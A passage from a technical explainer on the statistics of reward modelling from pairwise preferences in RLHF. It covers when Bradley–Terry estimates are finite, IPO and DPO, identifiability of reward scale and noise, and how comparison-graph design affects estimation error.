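Neither C nor D has ever beaten A or B. Raising the scores of A and B by the same amount doesn't change the predictions for A against B or C against D, and it improves the predictions for the other two pairs. Every further increase improves them again, so the estimated distance between the two groups is infinite.

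Lester Ford proved in 1957 that this problem is absent exactly when, for every division of the responses into two groups, some response in the first group has beaten some response in the second. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, also credit Zermelo's 1929 paper with the result and give an equivalent form using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. A finite and unique estimate exists if and only if one can follow the arrows from any response to any other, a property called strong connectivity.

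In the table above, no arrow leads from C or D back to A or B. Adding one record in which D beats B creates such an arrow. With D's score at 0, the estimates become 3.02 for A, 1.65 for B and −0.19 for C. These estimates are finite, but the distance between the A and B group and the C and D group now depends on that one judgement.

For a fixed set of responses with finite true rewards, the problem of infinite estimates disappears in the limit, because every pair that raters keep comparing eventually produces wins in both directions. Han and colleagues note that the estimate then converges to the true rewards, provided that the comparisons connect all the responses and the number of judgements for each compared pair grows without limit. Bong and Rinaldo give a condition that researchers can check before collecting data, if they have some idea of the true rewards. It requires enough Fisher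 information across the weakest link between groups of responses. When it holds, the chance of an infinite estimate is at most 2/√k for k responses, or 2 per cent for 10,000.

Preference data for language models are far from that limit. When raters judge each pair once, a reward class that scores each response separately has a finite estimate only if the wins form loops that connect all the responses to a prompt, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A prompt with two responses and one judgement has no such loop, so its estimated reward gap is infinite. A class that shares weights between responses can avoid this, but only with enough data. For the linear reward η · φ, the estimate is infinite whenever some direction in feature space scores the winner higher in at least one record and the loser higher in none. With 4,096 features and no more than 4,096 records, such a direction exists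 if the feature differences are linearly independent, because one can then solve for weights that score every winner exactly 1 above the loser.

### One-sided records and the trained policy

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace what infinite rewards do to the policy. Recall that developers choose the policy to maximise average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/τ), where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy. For two responses, this means

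π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ).

If the fitted gap is infinite, the best policy never outputs B, however large τ is, so the penalty has no effect on this pair.

Their example is a pair in which raters prefer response A with probability p = 0.8. If only three raters judge it, all three pick A just over half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The fitted policy then rules out a response that one rater in five would have preferred. Even when the sample reflects the true preference, the penalty has less effect as preferences approach certainty, because the log-odds rise faster as p nears 1. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the reward gap, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31.

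As a remedy, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-odds with the probability itself. The policy maximises the probability that its response beats one drawn from the policy that generated the data, minus the same KL penalty. This probability can't exceed 1, so a one-sided record has a limited effect. In the training loss, each record pulls log(π(winner)/π(loser)) − log(π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser)) towards the finite target 1/(2τ).

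For two responses that are equally likely under both the reference and the data-generating policy, the best policies give A these probabilities:

| τ | RLHF, A wins 80% | RLHF, A wins every record | IPO, A wins 80% | IPO, A wins every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.535 | 1 | 0.507 | 0.512 |

A lucky run of three votes for A can raise A's probability from 0.535 to 1 under RLHF at the strongest penalty, but only from 0.507 to 0.512 under IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three responses, with one judgement per pair and a consistent ranking. A method that fits the log-odds directly to the policy always ended up producing only the top response, whatever the value of τ, whereas IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large. These experiments used no language model and illustrate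 the algebra more than they test how serious the problem is in practice.

But IPO no longer estimates r\*, because its solution depends on how often a response wins against the responses in the data. Its loss also controls only the ratios between responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss doesn't keep the probability of each response close to its value under the reference policy. The probabilities of A and B could both fall from 0.2 to 0.1 without changing the loss on their comparison, and the lost probability would go to responses that no rater has judged.

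Developers who want an estimate of r\* can regularise the reward model instead. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF often works despite one-sided records because its reward models underfit, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. For example, suppose A wins all three of its comparisons with B, and developers add half the squared reward gap to the total loss. The estimated gap drops from infinity to 0.88, and with τ = 10 the policy gives A a probability of 0.52.

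With this kind of regularisation, the estimate can still converge to the true reward if the penalty stays fixed while the total loss grows with the number of records. After 10,000 judgements, 80 per cent of them for A, the penalty shifts the estimated gap by less than 0.001. But if developers add a penalty to the average loss, its relative weight never falls. If that penalty is 0.005 times the squared gap and the true gap is 1, the estimate tends to 0.95 as the number of records grows. Limiting all rewards to a fixed range also guarantees a finite estimate, but the range must contain the true rewards. Bong and Rinaldo consider it unrealistic in many settings to know such a range in advance.

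The argument of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues is compatible with the consistency proof. If every p lies strictly between 0 and 1 and raters keep judging the same pairs, pairs whose judgements all favour one response become rare, and the fitted reward gaps converge to the true gaps. If some p equals 1, the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards is wrong for that pair, and the proof doesn't apply. The argument matters in practice because most pairs in developers' datasets have only one judgement, and only the reward class and the regularisation keep the scores finite.

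### Fitting the policy directly

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which skips the reward model. DPO inserts the implicit reward τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy to maximise the probability of the recorded choices. The loss is the same, so the KL split and the consistency proof still apply, but realisability is now a condition on the policies that the language model can represent. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimiser and nothing else restricts the reward or the policy.

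Wills and colleagues relate the loss to a simpler measure, accuracy, which is how often the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. This accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss) below the best possible. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore lowers accuracy by at most 14 percentage points, and an excess loss of 0.0001 by at most 1.4.

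One-sided records are more dangerous for DPO, which has no separately regularised reward model to limit the scores. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proposes adding an explicit KL penalty to a loss closely related to DPO's, in which the reward is proportional to the log-probability that an ideal language model gives to a response. The paper proves that, even without the penalty, the fitted model's KL divergence from the ideal one shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The theorem assumes a finite class of models that contains the ideal one, data that cover the responses the ideal model would write, and bounded rewards, which rule out infinite estimates.

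## How much of the true reward can comparisons reveal?

Even if developers had unlimited comparisons of every pair, and so knew the preference distribution exactly, more than one reward could still fit it. How much these rewards can differ depends on what developers know about the noise in raters' choices.

### A separate constant for each prompt

Comparisons within a prompt can't detect a constant added to the rewards of all its responses, and the constant can be different for every prompt. If a reward model scores a poem at 3 and a proof at 8, that is no evidence that the proof is the better answer to its prompt. (Missing comparisons can leave further constants free within a prompt, as the next section explains.)

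These constants don't affect the trained policy. In the formula for the best policy, they multiply the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The constants also cancel when developers compare the average rewards of two policies on the same prompts. They matter when developers compare scores between prompts, for instance by discarding every prompt whose best response scores below 2.

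Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the prompts' constants relative to one another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. But raters comparing across prompts would have to decide whether a poem answers its prompt better than a proof answers its own, and the constants would depend on how they interpreted that question.

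### The scale of the reward

The usual Bradley–Terry formula also assumes a fixed amount of noise. A more general version is

p\*(A over B) = σ(β(r\*(A) − r\*(B))),

where a smaller noise parameter β means noisier choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) obtains the usual formula by setting the scale of the raters' logistic noise to 1, which corresponds to β = 1.

In the running example, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, A beats B 73.1 per cent of the time. Changing the rewards to 4, 2 and 0 and β to 0.5 leaves the probabilities for all three pairs unchanged, because the formula depends only on β times the reward difference. Even unlimited comparisons therefore can't distinguish raters with strong preferences who choose carelessly from raters with weaker preferences who choose carefully.

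Developers can fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) treats the reward as a weighted sum whose weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. If one user's fitted coefficients are 0.6 and 1.4, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 and the noise scale, 1/β, is 0.5. Another user with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7 has the same weights but a noise scale of 1. Under this convention, the two users differ only in noise, although the second user might instead care half as much.

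The scale of the rewards affects the policy that developers train with them. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the rewards 2, 1 and 0 give the three responses probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. Doubling the rewards to 4, 2 and 0 changes these to 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The policy depends on r/τ, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient τ.

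Kallus (2025) points out in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that the scale no longer matters if developers fix the policy's divergence from the reference instead of the penalty weight. The first policy above has a KL divergence of 0.27. To reach the same divergence with the rewards 4, 2 and 0, a developer would need τ = 2, which gives the same policy.

Fixing the divergence doesn't help if the amount of noise varies between prompts. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, interprets β as the attention that raters give a comparison, and proves that attention can't be separated from reward using choices alone. For example, raters may split evenly because two responses are almost equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice.

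Suppose one prompt asks for a restaurant suggestion and another for a mathematical proof, and each has two responses whose true rewards differ by 2. If raters judge the suggestions with β = 1 and the proofs with β = 0.25, the fitted gaps are 2 and 0.5. With τ = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy gives the better suggestion a probability of 88 per cent but the better proof only 62 per cent, and no single τ makes both probabilities correct. A fourfold difference in β is plausible, since Xing found that people's sensitivity to the true difference varied sixfold in a dataset of perceptual comparisons.

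### The shape of the noise

The link function is the curve that relates reward gaps to choice probabilities. Its shape determines how developers convert frequencies into distances. Suppose that A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent of the time, and nobody compares A with C. Three link functions fit these figures perfectly:

| Assumed noise | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C | Ratio of gaps | Predicted share for A over C |
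|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 2.20 | 0.41 | 5.4 | 93.1% |
| Normal | 1.28 | 0.25 | 5.1 | 93.8% |
| Uniform (straight-line link) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 100% |

All three rank the responses in the same order but can rank policies differently. For example, a policy that writes A with probability q and C otherwise has a higher average reward than one that always writes B if q exceeds 15.6 per cent under logistic noise, 16.5 per cent under normal noise and 20 per cent under uniform noise.

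Comparisons of A with C can test the link function, because the reward gap between A and C must equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. But even if developers knew the 90 and 60 per cent preference rates exactly, they would need about 6,000 judgements of A against C to separate the logistic and normal predictions by two standard errors.

Kallus proves that rich enough comparisons determine the reward up to scale and a constant for each prompt, even when the link function is unknown. Suppose two rewards, each with its own link function, fit the same preferences. The gap between two responses under one reward must then be an increasing function m of their gap under the other. Because gaps add up along a chain of responses, m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If the data include triples of responses with every combination of a gap u and a small gap v, then m must be a straight line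 through zero, so one reward is a multiple of the other plus a constant for each prompt.

One of Kallus's methods fits the policy and the link function together, and he proves that its policy converges to the best one within a given limit on divergence. In principle, then, developers do not need to assume a logistic curve. However, the proof requires the link function to be the same for every prompt, and it does not give a convergence rate for this method.

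### Choices without noise

As β increases, raters pick the better response more reliably, and in the limit every preference probability is 0 or 1. The rewards 2, 1 and 0 then produce the same choices as 100, 1 and 0. If the reward class can score each response separately, noise-free choices reveal only the order of the responses.

Restricting the class of reward functions can make the order of responses much more informative. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of correctness and clarity, and raters will give up one unit of correctness only for more than three units of clarity. Correctness must then have three times the weight of clarity. If the responses vary enough, their order alone determines all the weights up to a common scale factor.

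The economist Charles Manski used this idea in 1975 in his maximum score estimator. Given comparisons between pairs of responses, it selects the weights that most often give the winning response the higher score. It doesn't require a formula for the noise. It assumes only that raters pick the response with the higher true reward more than half the time. Doubling all the weights doesn't change the count, so the user must fix their scale by convention. The error also shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/3). Reducing it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many records, compared with 100 times for maximum likelihood with a correct noise model. Joel Horowitz published a smoothed version with better properties in 1992.

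In very simple classes, noise-free choices can even speed up estimation. In *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) study pairs of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The rater always picks the number with the higher probability density, which is the one closer to the mean, so each choice shows which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on. Because midpoints cluster around the mean, the interval of possible values shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs and a variance of 1, the interval is typically about 0.0004 wide, while the average of the 20,000 numbers has a standard error of 0.007. The method works because the shape of the reward is known in advance and only the mean has to be estimated. Jourdan and colleagues also warn that fitting the logistic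 loss to noise-free choices may lead to the wrong value, however many pairs there are.

Comparisons can be uninformative even when the class of candidates is small. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) considers a rater who always picks the more probable of two draws from an exponential distribution. The rater picks the smaller number whatever the distribution's rate, so the choices carry no information about the rate. If each draw is instead labeled good or bad according to whether its density exceeds a known threshold, the labels narrow the rate to two possible values, and the draws themselves indicate which is correct.

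### What a policy needs

Developers can tolerate ambiguity in the reward if every reward that fits the data leads to the same policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of data and policies unchanged. They study an agent that moves through a series of states and earns a reward at each step. A trajectory's return is its total reward, with each successive step discounted by a further factor of γ.

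One such change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state. Over a complete trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. Suppose raters compare complete trajectories from all starting states, with Bradley–Terry noise and a known β. Unlimited data then determine the reward except for potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every starting state, and except for the rewards of steps that no trajectory can reach. In RLHF, the prompt is the starting state. If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, Φ can differ between prompts, which is why each prompt has its own constant.

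Noise-free comparisons leave more freedom. They never fix the scale, and in some environments they also allow any monotone change that preserves the zero point. Skalse and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry noise reveals the size of reward differences, so noisy choices can contain more information than perfect ones. This depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. For rewards given to complete responses, the consequences are:

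| Change to the rewards | Noisy comparisons, β known | Noise-free comparisons | Optimal policy | KL-penalised policy, τ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant for one prompt | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Double every reward | Different | Same | Same | Different |
| Stretch the gaps unevenly, keeping the order | Different | Same | Same, unless outcomes are random | Different |

When outcomes are random, the best action can depend on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose one action always leads to B, and another leads to A or C with equal probability. If the rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the two actions are equally good. The second action is better if the rewards are 10, 1 and 0, and worse if they are 1.1, 1 and 0, although the order is the same in each case. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons are enough to find an optimal policy in a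 fixed environment, but that noise-free comparisons are not enough when outcomes are random.

### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate differences in reward between responses, because its purpose is to identify good ones. Their proposed goal is order consistency, meaning that the fitted reward ranks responses as the true reward does. In their view, any increasing transformation of the true reward suffices for uses such as sampling-based optimisation. This is correct when, for example, a developer generates sixteen responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, since only the order affects which response is kept.

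The order of the rewards doesn't determine the KL-penalised policy. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent, while rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 give 49.0, 44.4 and 6.6 per cent. The probabilities still differ if τ is adjusted so that both policies have a KL divergence of 0.27 from the reference, since the second set of rewards then gives 51.0, 44.9 and 4.0 per cent. Halpern and colleagues note that a weak penalty magnifies small errors in the reward. With τ = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses with equal reference probabilities makes the higher-reward response 7.4 times as likely as the other.

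Order is also insufficient when a policy can't give the best response to every prompt and has to trade one prompt against another. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, illustrate this with a model that must use the same strategy for three questions. The figures below follow their construction:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total reward |
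|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

R is best overall although it never comes first. If R earned 0.1 on each question, no comparison result would change, but R's total would be 0.3 and P would be best. Noise-free comparisons can't distinguish these cases, so no training method can choose correctly in both.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any pretrained model with m strategies and many more questions than strategies, there is a reward for which the best achievable average is at least on the order of √m times the average reached by training on noise-free preferences. This is a worst case, but they suggest that careful reasoning is a practical example of strategy R. On 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between two correct answers, one direct and one that backtracked to check or revise its steps.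 The model chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases. The test used a language model instead of human raters, so it shows only that such a bias is possible.

Noise of a known form can solve the problem. If Bradley–Terry raters have the same β on every prompt, their choices measure all reward gaps in the same unit, and the per-prompt constants cancel when developers compare two policies. But if the odds of choosing A over B equal the ratio of their rewards, choices reveal only ratios within each prompt, and multiplying all the rewards for one prompt by 100 doesn't change the odds. For this kind of noise, Zhao and colleagues prove an even larger worst-case loss, of order m.

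The dispute is therefore about whether noise has the same relation to importance on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a reason to doubt that it does. Nearly all raters will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly all will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore assigns the two corrections the same value, although the second matters far more. Trade-offs between examples do occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while fitting a policy with DPO, the loss on 27 of them ended higher than it began.

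### Asking how much better

Developers can also ask labellers how strongly they prefer one response to another. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Labellers reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. If the answers measure the true reward gaps and cover every prompt and response, maximising the average fitted reward selects the best available model.

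A policy trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with a squared error 56 per cent lower than one trained on binary choices. This suggests the payments contain information that the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't capture, though the first policy had an advantage because it was trained to predict payments. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley–Terry model because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence because the model assumes logistic noise in judgements of a given pair, but allows any distribution of true reward gaps across pairs. The payments were also hypothetical, and dividing each labeller's answers by their standard deviation assumes that all labellers care equally strongly overall.

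Developers may not need many numerical ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting-theory result in which a number of ratings proportional to log² m keeps the loss within a constant factor.

Graded labels such as "slightly better" are cheaper, but what they add depends on what they mean. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would prefer the response. If the labels are right on average, they lead to the same population loss as binary choices, so they identify nothing new about the reward. They do reduce the noise in a finite dataset. When the probability that people prefer a response is 0.731, a binary label has a variance of 0.197. If raters used only "same" (0.5) and "slightly better" (0.75), in proportions that average 0.731, the variance would be 0.004. Developers would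 still need a link function to turn 0.731 into a reward gap.

Response times may indicate how strong a preference is without an extra question. Xing found that they contained information about the size of perceptual differences that single choices lacked. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to train reward models, and on synthetic data it recovered reward distances better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With real text, response times also depend on how long the text takes to read, so a slow choice doesn't necessarily indicate a weak preference.

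## Which comparisons must the data contain, and how does the error shrink?

Suppose a prompt has four responses, and raters only compare A with B and C with D. The loss then depends only on r(A) − r(B) and r(C) − r(D). Adding 10 to the rewards of both A and B changes neither difference, so a reward that puts A and B far above C and D fits the data exactly as well as one that puts them far below. Bong and Rinaldo point out that responses from groups that raters never compare with each other can't be ranked, however much data there is.

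Comparing B with C would solve the problem, but accuracy then depends on that one comparison. Suppose the rewards of A, B, C and D fall in steps of 1, and raters compare A with B and C with D a million times each, but B with C only 100 times. The standard error of the estimated gap between A and D is 0.23, and nearly all of it comes from the 100 comparisons of B with C.

### The comparison graph

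A comparison graph has a point for each response and a line between any two responses that raters have compared. Each line's weight, m, is the number of judgements on that pair. The graph is connected if there is a path along the lines from any response to any other. Connectedness depends only on which pairs raters compared, whereas Ford's condition for a finite estimate also depends on which responses won.

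The graph's Laplacian, L, measures how strongly the comparisons connect the responses. It is a square matrix with a row and a column for each response. Each diagonal entry is the number of judgements that involve one response, and each other entry is minus the number of judgements between two responses. If v lists the error in every response's score, then

vᵀLv = Σ m_ij (v_i − v_j)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses i and j. The sum is large when the errors distort gaps that raters have judged many times, and zero when they distort none. The second-smallest eigenvalue of L, λ₂, is called the spectral gap. It is the smallest value of this sum among errors that average zero and whose squares add up to 1. In the four-response example, an error of +½ for A and B and −½ for C and D makes the sum zero, so λ₂ is 0. The spectral gap is positive exactly when the graph is connected.

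The spectral gap describes the error that is hardest to detect from the data. For a particular pair, the effective resistance is more informative. When each line's conductance is its Fisher information, this resistance is approximately the variance of the pair's estimated reward gap.

### A chain and a complete graph

Suppose a developer can collect 900 judgements comparing ten responses that are almost equally good. Raters could judge each of the nine neighbouring pairs in a chain 100 times, or each of the 45 pairs in a complete graph 20 times. Each judgement has a Fisher information of about 0.25.

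Resistances along a chain add up. Each of the nine links has a conductance of 25, so the variance of the estimated difference between the two ends is 9/25 = 0.36 and the standard error is 0.6. In a complete graph of k responses where every line has conductance c, the effective resistance between any two responses is 2/(kc). With k = 10 and c = 5, the variance is 2/50 = 0.04 and the standard error is 0.2. The table also shows the result for 100 responses and 9,900 judgements.

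| Design | Judgements per compared pair | Spectral gap | Standard error for neighbours | Standard error for the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 10 | 100 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Complete graph of 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chain of 100 | 100 | 0.099 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Complete graph of 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the same number of judgements, the complete graph is as accurate for every pair as the chain is for neighbours alone. Raters judge each pair in the complete graph of 100 responses only twice, but many indirect comparisons through other responses make up for that.

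Chains do better than direct comparisons when the responses differ greatly in quality. Suppose the ten responses have rewards of 0, 1, 2, ..., 9, and the developer only wants the gap between the best and the worst. If raters judge that pair directly 900 times, the formula gives a standard error of 3.0, and there is a 90 per cent chance that all 900 judgements favour the same response, which makes the estimate infinite. Spreading the 900 judgements along the chain reduces the standard error to 0.68, because comparisons between similar responses are much more informative. For this reason, Bong and Rinaldo weight each line by its Fisher information instead of the number of judgements.

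### Fixed and growing sets of responses

If the set of responses stays the same and raters keep judging every compared pair, any connected graph gives consistent estimates. Collecting 100 times as many judgements cuts every standard error in the table to a tenth. The chain of 100 needs 99 times as many judgements as the complete graph to estimate the gap between its ends with the same precision, but its estimate still converges.

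The situation is different when new records bring new responses. Suppose that each response meets ten others, once each, however many responses there are. Han and colleagues prove that when raters judge each pair at most once, the effective resistance between responses i and j, counting each judgement as a conductance of 1, is at least

1/d_i + 1/d_j − 2m_ij/(d_i d_j),

where d_i is the number of comparisons that involve i. With ten comparisons for each, this is 0.20 for two responses that never met. A judgement has a Fisher information of at most 0.25, so the variance is at least 0.8 and the standard error at least 0.89. It is the same for a thousand responses as for a million.

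More data can even produce a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose responses X and Y have true rewards of log 2 and −log 2, a gap of 1.39. Raters never compare X and Y directly. They compare each of a growing number of other responses, all with a true reward of 0, once with X and once with Y.

A response that wins or loses both of its comparisons gets an infinite score and provides no information about the gap between X and Y. Among the remaining responses, losing to X and beating Y is four times as common as the reverse. Maximum likelihood scores each of these responses halfway between X and Y, so each comparison spans half the gap. The fit matches that half to odds of 4 to 1, which makes it log 4, or 1.39. The estimated gap is therefore 2.77, twice its true value.

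Adding more responses doesn't correct the error, because each adds an unknown score and only two judgements to estimate it from. The estimate is therefore inconsistent, even though the graph is connected, the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the number of records is unlimited. More judgements per pair do reduce the error. For the same rewards, Han and colleagues calculate that with L judgements of each pair and N other responses, the bias is about 3/(4L) and the random error is about 3/√(NL). With L = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000, the bias is 0.00075 and the random error is about 0.0001.

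### Error bounds for growing sets

In 1999, Simons and Yao proved that if raters compare every pair of responses, the largest error tends to zero as the number of responses, k, grows. Their condition for a finite estimate allows the odds of the best response beating the worst to grow with k, but more slowly than √(k/log k). Comparing every pair takes a lot of labeling, since 10,000 responses form about 50 million pairs.

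Researchers later studied how few pairs are enough if developers choose them at random. If k responses have about log k comparisons each on average, the chance that a given response has none is about 1/k, so about one response is likely to have no comparisons. A 2020 theorem that Han and colleagues cite required about (log k)³ comparisons per response. For 10,000 responses, log k is 9.2 and (log k)³ is about 781. In 2022, Chen, Gao and Zhang reduced the requirement to a constant multiple of log k, which is the lowest possible order.

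Other researchers studied graphs that the developer doesn't choose at random. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on the best achievable error for an arbitrary graph. Both bounds depend on the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian. They describe these bounds as sharp, but *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that this isn't true for every graph. It also explains that the bounds cover the worst case, in which any response may occupy any position in the graph.

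The estimator that Shah and colleagues analysed needs a known limit on the size of the rewards, because the loss is almost flat at large reward gaps. Bong and Rinaldo removed this requirement by measuring an error of x as (√(|x| + 1) − 1)². This measure grows like x² when x is small and like |x| when x is large, which matches the shape of the loss.

Both papers bound the total error over all responses, which can be small even when the error on one response is large. A policy optimized for high scores could find that response, so a bound on the largest error is more useful.

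In October 2026, Han and colleagues published such a bound for general graphs. It requires the true rewards to stay within a fixed range as k grows, and λ₂ to grow faster than (log k)². With probability at least 1 − 1/k², the error in the reward gap between i and j is then at most a constant times

√(R_ij log k) + (log k)²/λ₂

for all pairs at once, where R_ij is the effective resistance between i and j. The first term is the pair's own standard error, enlarged by √(log k) because the bound must hold for every pair. The other term covers bias of the kind in the example of X and Y. In that graph λ₂ is 2L, however many other responses there are, and Han and colleagues use it to show that their bound needs this term.

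Long chains need many judgements to meet this condition. In a chain of 100 responses, each link needs about 21,500 judgements for the spectral gap λ₂ to reach (log k)², which is 21.2. A complete graph of 100 responses has a spectral gap of 100 with a single judgement per pair.

Han and colleagues study random designs in which each pair of responses has its own probability of being compared. With k responses, all errors tend to zero if k times the smallest of these probabilities grows faster than (log k)². For 10,000 responses, (log k)² is 85, so every pair's probability should be well above 0.0085. The condition restricts only the smallest probability, so developers can compare other pairs as often as they like. An earlier bound became weaker when some responses took part in far more comparisons than others.

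Unlike these designs, a typical preference dataset for language models has only two responses and one judgement for most prompts, and more data adds new prompts rather than more comparisons for the old ones. If the reward class fits a separate score to each response, none of these theorems guarantees convergence. Developers need a reward class in which judgements about one response also inform the scores of others.

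### Linear rewards

The simplest such class is the linear reward η · φ(x, y) with fixed features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound its error for d features and n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√((η̂ − η\*)ᵀ Σ (η̂ − η\*)) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where η̂ and η\* are the fitted and true weights. The matrix Σ is the average, over the recorded pairs, of (φ(A) − φ(B))(φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ, and C depends on the permitted size of the features and weights. (This form needs a Σ that can detect every permitted error in the weights; otherwise the bound includes a small extra term.)

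The left-hand side is the typical error in the reward gap over the pairs in the dataset. This error is at most of order √(d/n), however many different responses the dataset contains. The smallest LLaMA model has 4,096 features, so √(d/n) is 0.1 at about 410,000 comparisons and 0.01 at about 41 million. If every response has its own feature, d equals the number of responses and Σ is the Laplacian divided by n, as Zhu and colleagues note. The linear bound therefore extends the theory of comparison graphs to responses that share features.

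Averaging over the recorded pairs has a serious drawback, which two features are enough to show. Let the first be 1 for a formal response and 0 for an informal one, and let the second be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose that every recorded pair consists of a correct and an incorrect response, both formal, so that their features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is always (0, 1), and

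Σ = [0 0; 0 1].

The reward gap between the two responses is η₂, whatever η₁ is, so weights of (0, 1), (5, 1) and (−5, 1) have the same loss on every dataset of this kind. The error on the left-hand side of the bound is |η̂₂ − η₂\*|, which can shrink to zero while η̂₁ remains arbitrary. If the policy writes a correct but informal response, its learned reward is η̂₁ lower than that of a correct formal one, and the raters have provided no evidence about this difference. Developers can set η̂₁ to 0 by penalising large weights, but that amounts to assuming that raters don't care about tone.

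Rare variation is only slightly better than none. Suppose 100 pairs in a million differ only in tone and the rest only in correctness. If raters' choices are close to even, the standard error is 0.2 for tone (η₁) and 0.002 for correctness (η₂). Collecting more data in the same proportions reduces both errors, but the error for tone remains about 100 times as large.

Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing new comparisons whose feature differences the existing data cover worst. The rule is to find the pair with the largest value of

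(φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ(A) − φ(B)),

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that makes the inverse exist. In the example with 100 pairs in a million, two responses that differ only in tone score close to 10,000 if λ is tiny, and two that differ only in correctness score about 1. The system would therefore ask raters about tone next. The rule can only find gaps in the features that the model already has, so it wouldn't detect a quality of the text that φ fails to represent.

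Developers can also get more comparisons per prompt by asking raters to rank several responses. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, and split each ranking into all its pairs, which form a complete graph for that prompt. Zhu and colleagues assume that raters choose a favorite response, then a favorite among those left, and so on, with probabilities proportional to e^r at each step. They prove that fitting the reward model to the pairs then also gives an error of order √(d/n), where n is now the number of rankings. In the limit of many rankings, fitting each ranking as a whole is more precise than fitting its pairs separately, because the pairs from one ranking aren't independent.

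### Connectivity between training and test data

The bound of Zhu and colleagues limits the error on comparisons like those in the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues introduce a measure of connectivity that extends such a limit to other comparisons. Take any two candidate rewards, f and g, and calculate how much they disagree about reward gaps:

connectivity = the smallest value, over all f and g, of (mean squared disagreement on training comparisons) / (mean squared disagreement on test comparisons).

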